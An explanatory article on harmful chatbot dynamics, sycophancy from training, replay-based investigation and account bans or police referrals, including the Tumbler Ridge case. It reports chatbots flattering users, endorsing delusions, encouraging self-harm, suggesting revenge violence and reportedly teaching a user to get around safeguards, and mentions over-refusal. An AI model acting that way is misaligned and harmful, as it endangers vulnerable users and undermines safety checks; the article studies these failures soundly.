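# Punishing the user or fixing the model when a chatbot conversation goes wrong

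## What goes wrong in chatbot conversations and what a company can change

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude take on almost any request, while companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a persona to talk to. Most conversations end without trouble. In a few, the user and the chatbot push each other toward harm over many messages, even if no single message looks dangerous. This pattern is a *harmful interaction dynamic*. A company that finds one can respond in two broad ways. A *user-side measure*, such as a ban, a limit, an age gate or a forced break, changes what the person may do with the service. A *model-side measure*, such as a refusal or retraining, changes what the chatbot says or does.

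### How a chatbot composes a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. The model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples; *post-training* then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A company can therefore change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model.

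The model keeps no memory between replies. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request for text as independent, so the surrounding software has to resend the earlier messages every time. A *turn* is one user message and the reply to it. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the input for each turn contains all the earlier messages and replies plus the new message. If the chatbot calls a user's theory of physics a breakthrough at turn 20, then from turn 21 onward the model computes its replies from text that includes that praise and the user's delighted response.

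Accuracy and recall also degrade as the input grows, according to Anthropic. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how this can affect safety. The researchers had a range of models write the next reply in 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% if 350 earlier messages were placed before the same passage. The researchers never fed a tested model's replies back into the conversation, so the figures show how a model responds to a history that another chatbot helped to write, but not where the model would have taken the conversation by itself.

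### Why training can reward agreement

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless of the truth. Post-training is a likely source. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, and the developers score them and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

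People often like to hear that they are right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what follows when that preference gets into the scores. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on people's ratings.) In their idealised version of the procedure, training reweights every possible reply:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

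Here β stands for how strongly the training favors replies with high rewards. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30 times in 100, and training gives agreeing replies a reward of 1 and correcting replies 0. After training, the model endorses the belief about 54 times in 100 at β = 1 and about 76 times at β = 2. The training has made a kind of reply the model already gave more common, without teaching it anything new about the facts.

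Real reward signals favour agreeing with the user on a minority of prompts. Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user had signalled a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, optimising for the reward made the model more truthful. These were short exchanges about checkable facts, so applying the result to a lonely user late at night requires a further inference.

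On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Tests before the launch had looked good, partly because the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The update combined several changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they had probably amplified the shift in behaviour.

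### Four harmful dynamics

In a *delusional spiral*, a person's confidence in a false belief grows over a conversation that keeps confirming it. Researchers have also simulated this process. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. According to Michigan Public (2026), the conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon credited Brooks with a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he had not graduated from high school, ChatGPT countered that too. Fortune (2025) reported that the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He stopped believing in the framework after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

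Chat logs from other users show that both the user and the chatbot contribute when a conversation goes wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of theirs. These percentages are approximate because an AI model labelled the messages, and it matched the majority of human labellers on 77.9% of a checked sample. The study also cannot show how often such harm occurs, because it included only people who reported it. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but every model that *DelusionEval* tested in 2026 also produced some of the same behaviours.

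*Emotional reliance* is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. That remark alone is hardly alarming, but much depends on the chatbot's reply. In the 19 users' logs, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. When either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to run more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who are already attached may both write such messages and stay longer.

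OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that violates its safeguards. Warning signs may also be spread across separate chats, with hints of intent in one and an ordinary-looking request in another. The 19 users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%.

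In the last of the four, a user draws the model into planning violence against other people. On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier closed her ChatGPT account and considered alerting the police but did not, and that she evaded the ban with a second account. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes one of the lawsuits that followed, which alleges that ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation". The contents of the second account are not public, so the model's contribution is still only alleged. The logs of the 19 users do document an exchange in which a man wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge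 with her beside him. Moore and colleagues give the share of violent messages that met with encouragement as a third in one place and 17% in another, so the frequency is unclear even within this small group.

### Where a company can intervene

The bluntest measure a company can take is to act against the user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Automated tools first flag a conversation. These tools include *classifiers*, which are separate programs that label messages, conversations or users, for example as risky or under age. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and either dismiss it or act on it. They can go as far as banning the user and, if they see an imminent and credible risk to others, notifying the police. Users can appeal.

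The human review matters because classifiers produce *false positives*, harmless conversations or people flagged by mistake, and these can outnumber the correct flags when dangerous users are rare. If one user in 10,000 is dangerous and a classifier is right 99% of the time, then among a million users it will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones.

A company can leave the account open and limit the session instead, by capping messages or interrupting long chats. The interruption can be very mild. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI introduced a reminder to ask users whether it is a good time for a break, which they can decline by clicking "Keep chatting", an option they wouldn't have with a forced break.

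An age check sorts people earlier still, before a conversation starts. Excluding users identified as minors is a user-side measure, as when Character.AI announced an end to open-ended roleplay for users under 18. But a company can also let teenagers in and give them different replies. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parents linked accounts, with age-appropriate rules for the model's behaviour turned on by default.

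The smallest change a company can make on the model side is to a single reply. The chatbot can refuse, answer in part, or redirect the person to a hotline, and a classifier can block a bad answer after the model has written it. The typical error is *over-refusal*, which means declining a request that was safe to answer. Retraining changes the model's weights, so it affects every later conversation, including those of people who were never at risk. *Activation steering* doesn't change the weights, and it lasts only while engineers apply it. As a model processes text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, and engineers can shift those numbers, for instance away from a pattern that accompanies flattery.

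Some measures change the model's replies but also affect the user in other ways. *Routing* sends a sensitive message to a different model from the one the user chose. It counts as a model-side measure because it changes the reply, but it also overrides the user's choice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced OpenAI's "safety summaries", which are short notes about worrying things in a user's earlier chats. These also change the replies, but they require keeping a temporary file on the user.

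A model that ends the chat is harder to classify as punishing the user or fixing the model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes such a feature, for extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. The model's output closes the thread to further messages, but the user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message. Anthropic built the feature mainly in case the model has welfare to protect, and directs Claude not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. It therefore does little about the self-harm dynamic, where leaving the person alone could be the worst response.

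### Punishing and protecting

Whether a measure is user-side or model-side depends on where the company acts, not why. A measure *punishes* when the company imposes it as a mark of blame for what the user did, and *protects* when the company imposes it because of what may happen next to the user or somebody else.

A week's suspension can be a punishment or a protective measure. As punishment, it needs a rule that the person broke, a length that fits the breach, and an appeal to check whether the person really did it. A protective suspension doesn't require wrongdoing. It should end when the danger has passed, and it makes little sense without some offer of help, since a person in a delusional spiral or a suicidal crisis may lose the only thing they have been talking to. Closing an account completes a punishment, but it doesn't keep other people safe if the person opens a second account.

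Companies tend to mix blame and prevention. OpenAI writes that its bans for violence make clear to users that "they have crossed a line", which is the language of blame. But it also tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, which only makes sense as prevention. Users may not be able to tell the difference, and a suspension that the company means kindly can still feel like a penalty.

The choice among these measures depends on who bears the burden, whether the measure reduces harm, and what it implies about who or what is at fault. A ban burdens the banned user, who may have been flagged by mistake, while retraining may give all users a blander or more cautious chatbot. Either measure can be visible without reducing harm. A ban also implies that the user is at fault, whereas retraining implies a fault in the product. These considerations can favour different measures, because the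 easiest place to stop a harm may be far from its cause. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised after Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police to the banned account, which was a failure in handling a user. The lawsuit alleges the same failure and also claims that OpenAI knowingly released a defective product.

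## Finding out whether the fault lies with the user, the model or the exchange

Investigators can learn a lot about why a conversation went wrong by rerunning it with one thing changed. They can give the same messages to another model, have a different user talk to the same model, or clear the history and send only the latest message. These tests can show what caused the problem, but deciding who is to blame takes further argument, and courts have their own rules for that.

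### Running the conversation again

In a replay test, investigators cut the transcript just before the harmful reply and have another model write the next reply. If that model tries to calm the user, the user's messages did not make the harmful reply inevitable, and the original model could have done better. If every model tested fails, the conversation may be unusually hard, or the models may share a weakness from similar training, and the test can't show which.

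Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. The team then gave the conversation to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side, and human raters scored what the models wrote next. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave risky replies, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant mostly resisted the delusion. The safer models often admitted earlier mistakes so that the change of course would not feel like a betrayal. Since Lee's words were the same every time, the difference must come from the models. However, the test covered only one invented user with one delusion.

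A replay covers only the next reply, so it can't show whether a real user who was contradicted would have calmed down, argued or left. Comparing a new model with the transcript alone also overstates the improvement, because investigators pick conversations that went badly, and even the original model will probably do better on a second try. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o for *DelusionEval*, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, against 86.2% in the original transcripts, although other models had written some of the originals. It is fairer to compare the new model with fresh replies from the old one.

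Replays also tend to use a developer interface, which sends text straight to a model, whereas most people use an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the developer interface and half in ChatGPT. GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference between the two, in the opposite direction. When the researchers tested one developer version again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. An investigator should therefore use the same product as the user, in the same version if it still exists.

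Changing the user while keeping the model fixed tests whether the model treats everyone this way. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports that when open-source models validated a delusional user's feelings, 73–81% of those replies were unsafe, compared with 28–38% in matched conversations about distress alone. But across all the models, a delusion made intervention more likely when the distress was mild. Because the same change in the user made some models more careful and others more dangerous, the user's delusion is at best a partial explanation.

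*AI Psychosis* (2026) builds simulated users from the histories of Reddit posters. Its examples of delusion-related posts come from forums on paranoia and hearing voices, while its control examples come from forums on cooking and engineering. The two groups of users differ in topic as well as vulnerability, so if a chatbot behaves worse with the first group, the reason may be that those topics gave it more chances to say something harmful.

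If a bad reply disappears when the user's last message is sent without the history, the earlier turns contributed to it. Nicholls and colleagues tried their test prompts with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. The risky models tended to get worse as the history grew, and the safer ones intervened more. A short history may have little effect. In a test described in *Please Reach Out* (2026), adding one message before a user's disclosure of symptoms usually changed how often models recommended professional help only slightly.

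Testing the model in a new conversation has a weakness, because it removes both the user's earlier messages and the chatbot's replies. Investigators could keep the user's messages and replace the chatbot's replies with neutral ones, but the user would then be responding to replies that are no longer there. Investigators also need to clear any notes the service keeps between chats, because these can carry information from earlier conversations into the new one.

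### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

Nobody can ethically lead real people into delusions to see who is responsible. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the process instead. Their user is an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. She is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous, and the true answer is no. Each round of conversation has four steps:

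1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random according to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in about 70% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws some facts that bear on the question, such as a study's result or a report of a side effect. It does not know the true answer.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply gives one of them at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the claim is false.
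4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The *sycophancy rate*, written π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The *naive user* takes every reply to be impartial. The *informed user* knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but does not know π, so she estimates π from the conversation while trying to answer the original question.

Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence in the falsehood and ran each conversation for 100 rounds. They tried values of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations for each value. They counted a conversation as a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if the user ever became at least 99% confident in the falsehood.

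In their settings the chatbot draws two facts per round. Each fact points toward the falsehood with probability 3/5 if the falsehood is true, and 2/5 if it is not. When the naive user hears such a fact, Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds:

new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

One confirming fact raises her belief from 50% to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Eleven in a row raise it to 98.9%, and a twelfth raises it past 99%.

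An impartial chatbot rarely convinces her of the falsehood. Because the claim is false, only 40% of the facts the chatbot reports support it, and her belief tends to drift toward the truth. The chance that the supporting facts ever outnumber the others by twelve is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic but may report only true facts. When the user states the falsehood, it can support her unless both of its facts favour the truth, which has probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 36%. So it shows her a fact favouring the falsehood in 64% of those rounds, and the drift reverses.

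When she voices the truth, the chatbot supports that too, so she sees a fact favouring the falsehood only if both facts favour it, which happens in 16% of rounds. When her belief in the falsehood is 50%, she voices each opinion half the time, so she sees a fact favouring the falsehood in 40% of rounds on average, the same as with the impartial chatbot. Flattery therefore amplifies whichever way she already leans, whether that is towards the truth or the falsehood. Once her belief in the falsehood passes about 71%, which takes three confirming facts in a row from the start, the average round strengthens it.

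A sycophantic chatbot that may also lie is worse, because it can always find support for the user's opinion. At π = 1, half of the simulated naive users ended in a catastrophic spiral and the other half became just as sure of the truth, depending on which opinion they voiced first. Even at π = 0.1, catastrophic spirals were clearly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer. This is the simulation's best evidence that flattery has an effect beyond that of ordinary error.

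Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true facts, a model-side measure, lowered the rate of catastrophic spirals for naive users, but that rate still rose with the chatbot's sycophancy rate, π. Warning users about sycophancy lowered the spiral rate much further. When informed users faced a chatbot that could lie, the spiral rate stayed above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then fell as π increased from about 0.6, because constant flattery is easy to notice. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models have sycophancy rates of 50–70%.

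Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem either. At π = 0.2 and above, spirals were more common with a truthful chatbot and an informed user than with an impartial chatbot. The informed user did worse with the truthful flatterer than with the lying one. Chandra and colleagues suspect the reason is that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces for her to detect.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that delusional spirals are not a symptom of "lazy, irrational, or fallacious thinking" by users. Their simulation supports part of this conclusion by showing that good reasoning is not enough protection, so a company cannot infer from a spiral that the person reasoned badly. It does not show that bad reasoning plays no part in real cases, because they simulated only ideal reasoners. To show that, they would have to simulate users who reason worse and find that those users fare no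 worse. The naive and informed users in the simulation differ only in what they assume about the chatbot, and that difference had a large effect.

The starting belief also matters. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance that she has discovered a new branch of mathematics is already partly convinced. If the naive user began at 1% instead, she would need 23 confirming facts in a row rather than 12, and she would almost always voice the truth at first, which the chatbot would reinforce. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rates in every condition, though the differences between conditions remain. The simulated user also has no friends, search engine or second chatbot to consult, whereas Allan Brooks escaped his spiral with help from such an outside source.

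Still, real cases give some support to the finding about informed users. Brooks kept talking to ChatGPT after he came to suspect that it was flattering him. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Two cases can't establish how much a warning helps, but they show that suspicion alone may not be enough to protect a user.

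### From feedback loop to chat logs

Chandra and colleagues assumed a user with no psychological weaknesses, but the feedback loop proposed earlier in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) depends on them. People favour information that fits what they already believe and drift toward comforting conclusions. Chatbots tend to agree, and they adapt to the conversation so far. A worried user voices a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the user returns with a stronger claim for it to agree with. If the user also grows attached to the chatbot and sees less of other people, fewer people are around to object.

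As a first test, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But the "user" was also a language model, with the same tendency to go along with its partner, so the experiment did not test the human side of the exchange. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

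In their March 2026 study, Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from real users, whom they recruited through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who report emotional harm from AI. After they excluded logs without signs of delusion, 4,761 conversations from 19 people remained. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 *codes*, or definitions of things a user or chatbot might do in a message. An AI model was then given each message, together with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the most serious ones.

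Several codes have one version for the user and one for the chatbot, which lets readers compare the two. The figures below are averages across the 19 people, so the person who supplied almost a third of the messages counts no more than anyone else.

| Behaviour | Share of user's messages | Share of chatbot's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 29.4% |
| Raises mystical or pseudoscientific themes | 19.3% | 41.7% |
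| Implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 21.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Expresses friendship or partnership | 21.6% | 10.8% |

The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did, but the absolute figures are probably too high. In 280 randomly chosen checks, the AI model found a match 49 times, while the majority of human labellers found one only 25 times. The model was especially unreliable on grand significance, where the humans confirmed just 4 of its 13 matches, so the 37.5% that Moore and colleagues report for that behaviour is doubtful. For delusions, the humans confirmed 9 of 12 matches in chatbot messages and 8 of 12 in user messages. The error therefore affects both sides about equally, and the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure.

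Counts don't show whether the user or the chatbot started the problem, but the summaries of individual logs include examples of both. In one, the chatbot dismissed articles the user had brought as evidence against its claims, and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something hidden. In another, the chatbot invented a "Stillness Wave Theory" after the user asked for mind-blowing insights. In a third, the user asked the chatbot to disregard reality.

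Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied the order of events in the logs of 19 people from the same project. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of later ones, by an amount that fades over time. In the model, the user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages as well as their own. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the logs much worse, which suggests that the chatbots did more than echo delusions that would have run their course anyway.

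A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence alone multiplied the odds of a delusional statement by more than seven. Users' earlier messages had that much influence on their later ones in only 2.8% of user messages. The chatbot's influence on itself fits with how chatbots work, since the model receives every earlier reply as input. It also suggests that investigators should test whether a model can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one.

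Mehta and colleagues are careful about causation, since their method shows only that the chatbot's past messages help to predict the user's next ones. Something outside the chat, such as a run of sleepless nights, could drive both. A user's early instruction to stay in character might also keep the replies delusional for hours, and the statistical model could then attribute the effect of that instruction to the chatbot. Because everybody in the sample had been harmed, the data can't show which behaviours lead to a spiral and which are common in any long, intimate chat. That would require logs from similar people whose conversations went well.

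### Prior illness and intent

The rival explanation is that many of these people were already ill or becoming ill, and would have developed delusions without a chatbot. People have long had delusions that radios were listening to them or satellites were tracking them, and nobody concludes that the devices caused the illness. Contradicting a delusion often fails, so a chatbot that disagreed might not have helped much. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin accepts the resemblance but says that a chatbot, unlike a radio, responds to the belief and can reinforce it.

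The logs contain some evidence of illness. Fifteen of the 19 users said in at least five messages that they had a mental disorder, and 16 expressed isolation in at least five. But the code for disorders includes self-diagnoses, human labellers confirmed only 6 of the 10 matches they checked, and Moore and colleagues had no medical records. A user may also have first mentioned a disorder after the spiral began. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise says that the diagnoses of most people in published cases are unknown. It also objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, the old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from an ill person to a healthy companion, because a chatbot is not an ill person.

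Clinical research gives reason to expect that illness raises the risk. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from very little evidence. In terms of Chandra's simulation, they might multiply their odds by more than 1.5 for each confirming fact and need far fewer than twelve facts. Dohnány and colleagues add that people with psychiatric diagnoses are lonelier on average, which may lead to longer chats. Two of them also report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics. But people like Torres and Brooks had no psychiatric history. Nicholls and colleagues also note cases without one, alongside others that involved earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use or lack of sleep. They think it is not yet possible to separate the cases a chatbot caused from those it worsened or merely accompanied.

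Prior illness can therefore be part of the cause, and it may explain why one user spirals when thousands of others who get the same flattery do not. But it doesn't rule out a fault in the model, since the safer models in the replay test handled the same vulnerable user better. Nor does illness make the user blameworthy. If anything, it strengthens the case for protecting users rather than punishing them.

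A company could reasonably punish a person who deliberately steers a chatbot toward harm. Deliberate pressure can work. *Please Reach Out* reports that nearly all the models in its tests referred users to professional help less often in adversarial contexts. But intent is hard to recognise in a transcript. People who set out to break a model's safeguards often begin harmlessly and escalate step by step, so that each reply makes the next request look normal. Nicholls and colleagues point out that the same thing may happen when the user has no such aim.

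Even an apparent attempt to evade safeguards can be ambiguous. One of the 19 users asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then repeatedly refined the message and pasted it into one conversation after another. To an enforcement team, this would look like an attempt to defeat a safety system. Moore and colleagues read it as a ritual for keeping a companion alive, and in many of the other logs they found the same fear that "their" chatbot would be erased.

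## Suspending accounts and reporting users to the police

A company's enforcement staff usually have to act before anyone has determined what a user intended. Suspending the account is the most drastic action they can take directly against the user. If they think someone outside the conversation is in danger, they can also report the user to the police.

### From automated flag to police referral

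OpenAI typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked reply, and bans accounts only for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. But it has a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist in violence, and aims to revoke access as soon as it determines that the user has committed a bannable offence. The table shows the steps as the company has described them.

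| Step | Who decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Automated tools | Signals of a possible violation or harmful activity |
| Warning or blocked reply | Mostly automated tools | Content that may break the usage policies |
| Review | Trained staff | A violation in context, or signs that the user may commit violence |
| Ban | OpenAI, after review | A "bannable offense" |
| Appeal | OpenAI | Whether the first outcome was correct |
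| Search for other accounts | A detection system | Signs that a banned person has returned |
| In-depth investigation | Staff using structured criteria | Indicators of potentially serious real-world harm |
| Police referral | OpenAI, with advice from outside experts | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |

These thresholds leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's description doesn't specify which violations lead to a warning and which to a ban. It also omits whether someone new reviews appeals, which matters because a second review by the same team with the same information is a weak check on the first.

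The threshold for reporting users to the police covers harm to other people. When users talk about harming themselves, ChatGPT is supposed to direct them to crisis resources, and OpenAI may contact someone close to them. Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's may be notified if the system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. In April 2026, the company announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive similar notices.

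The police can also ask the company for data. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) hands over user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. These figures cover only requests from governments, so they don't show how often OpenAI goes to the police.

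### Why most flags for a rare condition are wrong

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably.

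Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the people with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both error rates are assumptions. Among a million users, the result is:

- people with signs: 1,000,000 × 0.0007 = 700
- correct flags: 700 × 0.95 = 665
- wrong flags: 999,300 × 0.01 = 9,993
- share of flags that are correct: 665 ÷ (665 + 9,993) ≈ 6%

About 15 flags are wrong for every correct one, even though the classifier is wrong about few of the people it assesses. With the same error rates, 12% of flags for suicidal planning would be correct, because it is about twice as common.

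The company can make the classifier stricter. If it caught only 80% of the true cases but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would produce 560 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. The share of correct flags would rise to 36%, but the classifier would miss 140 people instead of 35.

Human review helps too, but with the original classifier, staff would have to read 10,658 flagged cases for every million users, or more than a million for every 100 million. If they confirmed 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirmed 10% of the wrong ones, about 600 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones would remain per million users. Even experts disagree about conversations like these. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

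If the company banned everyone the original classifier flagged, 94% of the banned people would not have the condition it was meant to detect. The bans would be justified only if they helped each correctly flagged person at least 15 times as much as they harmed each wrongly flagged one. They might not help the correctly flagged people at all, since psychosis doesn't break the rules and a ban provides no care.

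A gentler response to the same flag is much easier to defend. If the chatbot asks how the person is sleeping or mentions a helpline, 665 people who may need help get some, and 9,993 others get a slightly odd message. These unneeded messages become a bigger problem if they keep coming. If the 1% error fell on random people each week, about 41% of harmless users would get at least one wrong flag in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists, nurses and worried relatives.

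OpenAI's October estimates don't cover planned violence. If it is rarer than what they do cover, an even larger share of the flags will be wrong, but a correct one may save lives. So it can make sense for staff to investigate flags even when nearly all of them are wrong, as long as nobody bans or reports a user based on a flag alone.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia. According to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that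 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

Victims and their families give a different account. Bond reports that they allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors played no role.

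If OpenAI is right, trained staff applied a threshold that turned out to be too narrow, and looser criteria would fix that. Looser criteria would not fix the problem if the plaintiffs are right, because the threshold may have mattered less than who had the power to overrule the staff.

OpenAI's system for spotting people who return after a ban missed Van Rootselaar's second account, which the company found only after her name became public. The ban may have made her harder to assess, because anyone who saw her new messages would have lacked the history that led to it. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a journalist's finding that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards.

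On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted 27 people wounded.

Two weeks later, Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Solomon was disappointed that they had presented "no substantial new safety measures". O'Leary sent the letter two days after the meeting, promising direct points of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

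The most important change was to the criteria for referring users to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. But O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the company had apparently begun to revise them before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention a review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have brought this account back to OpenAI's attention.

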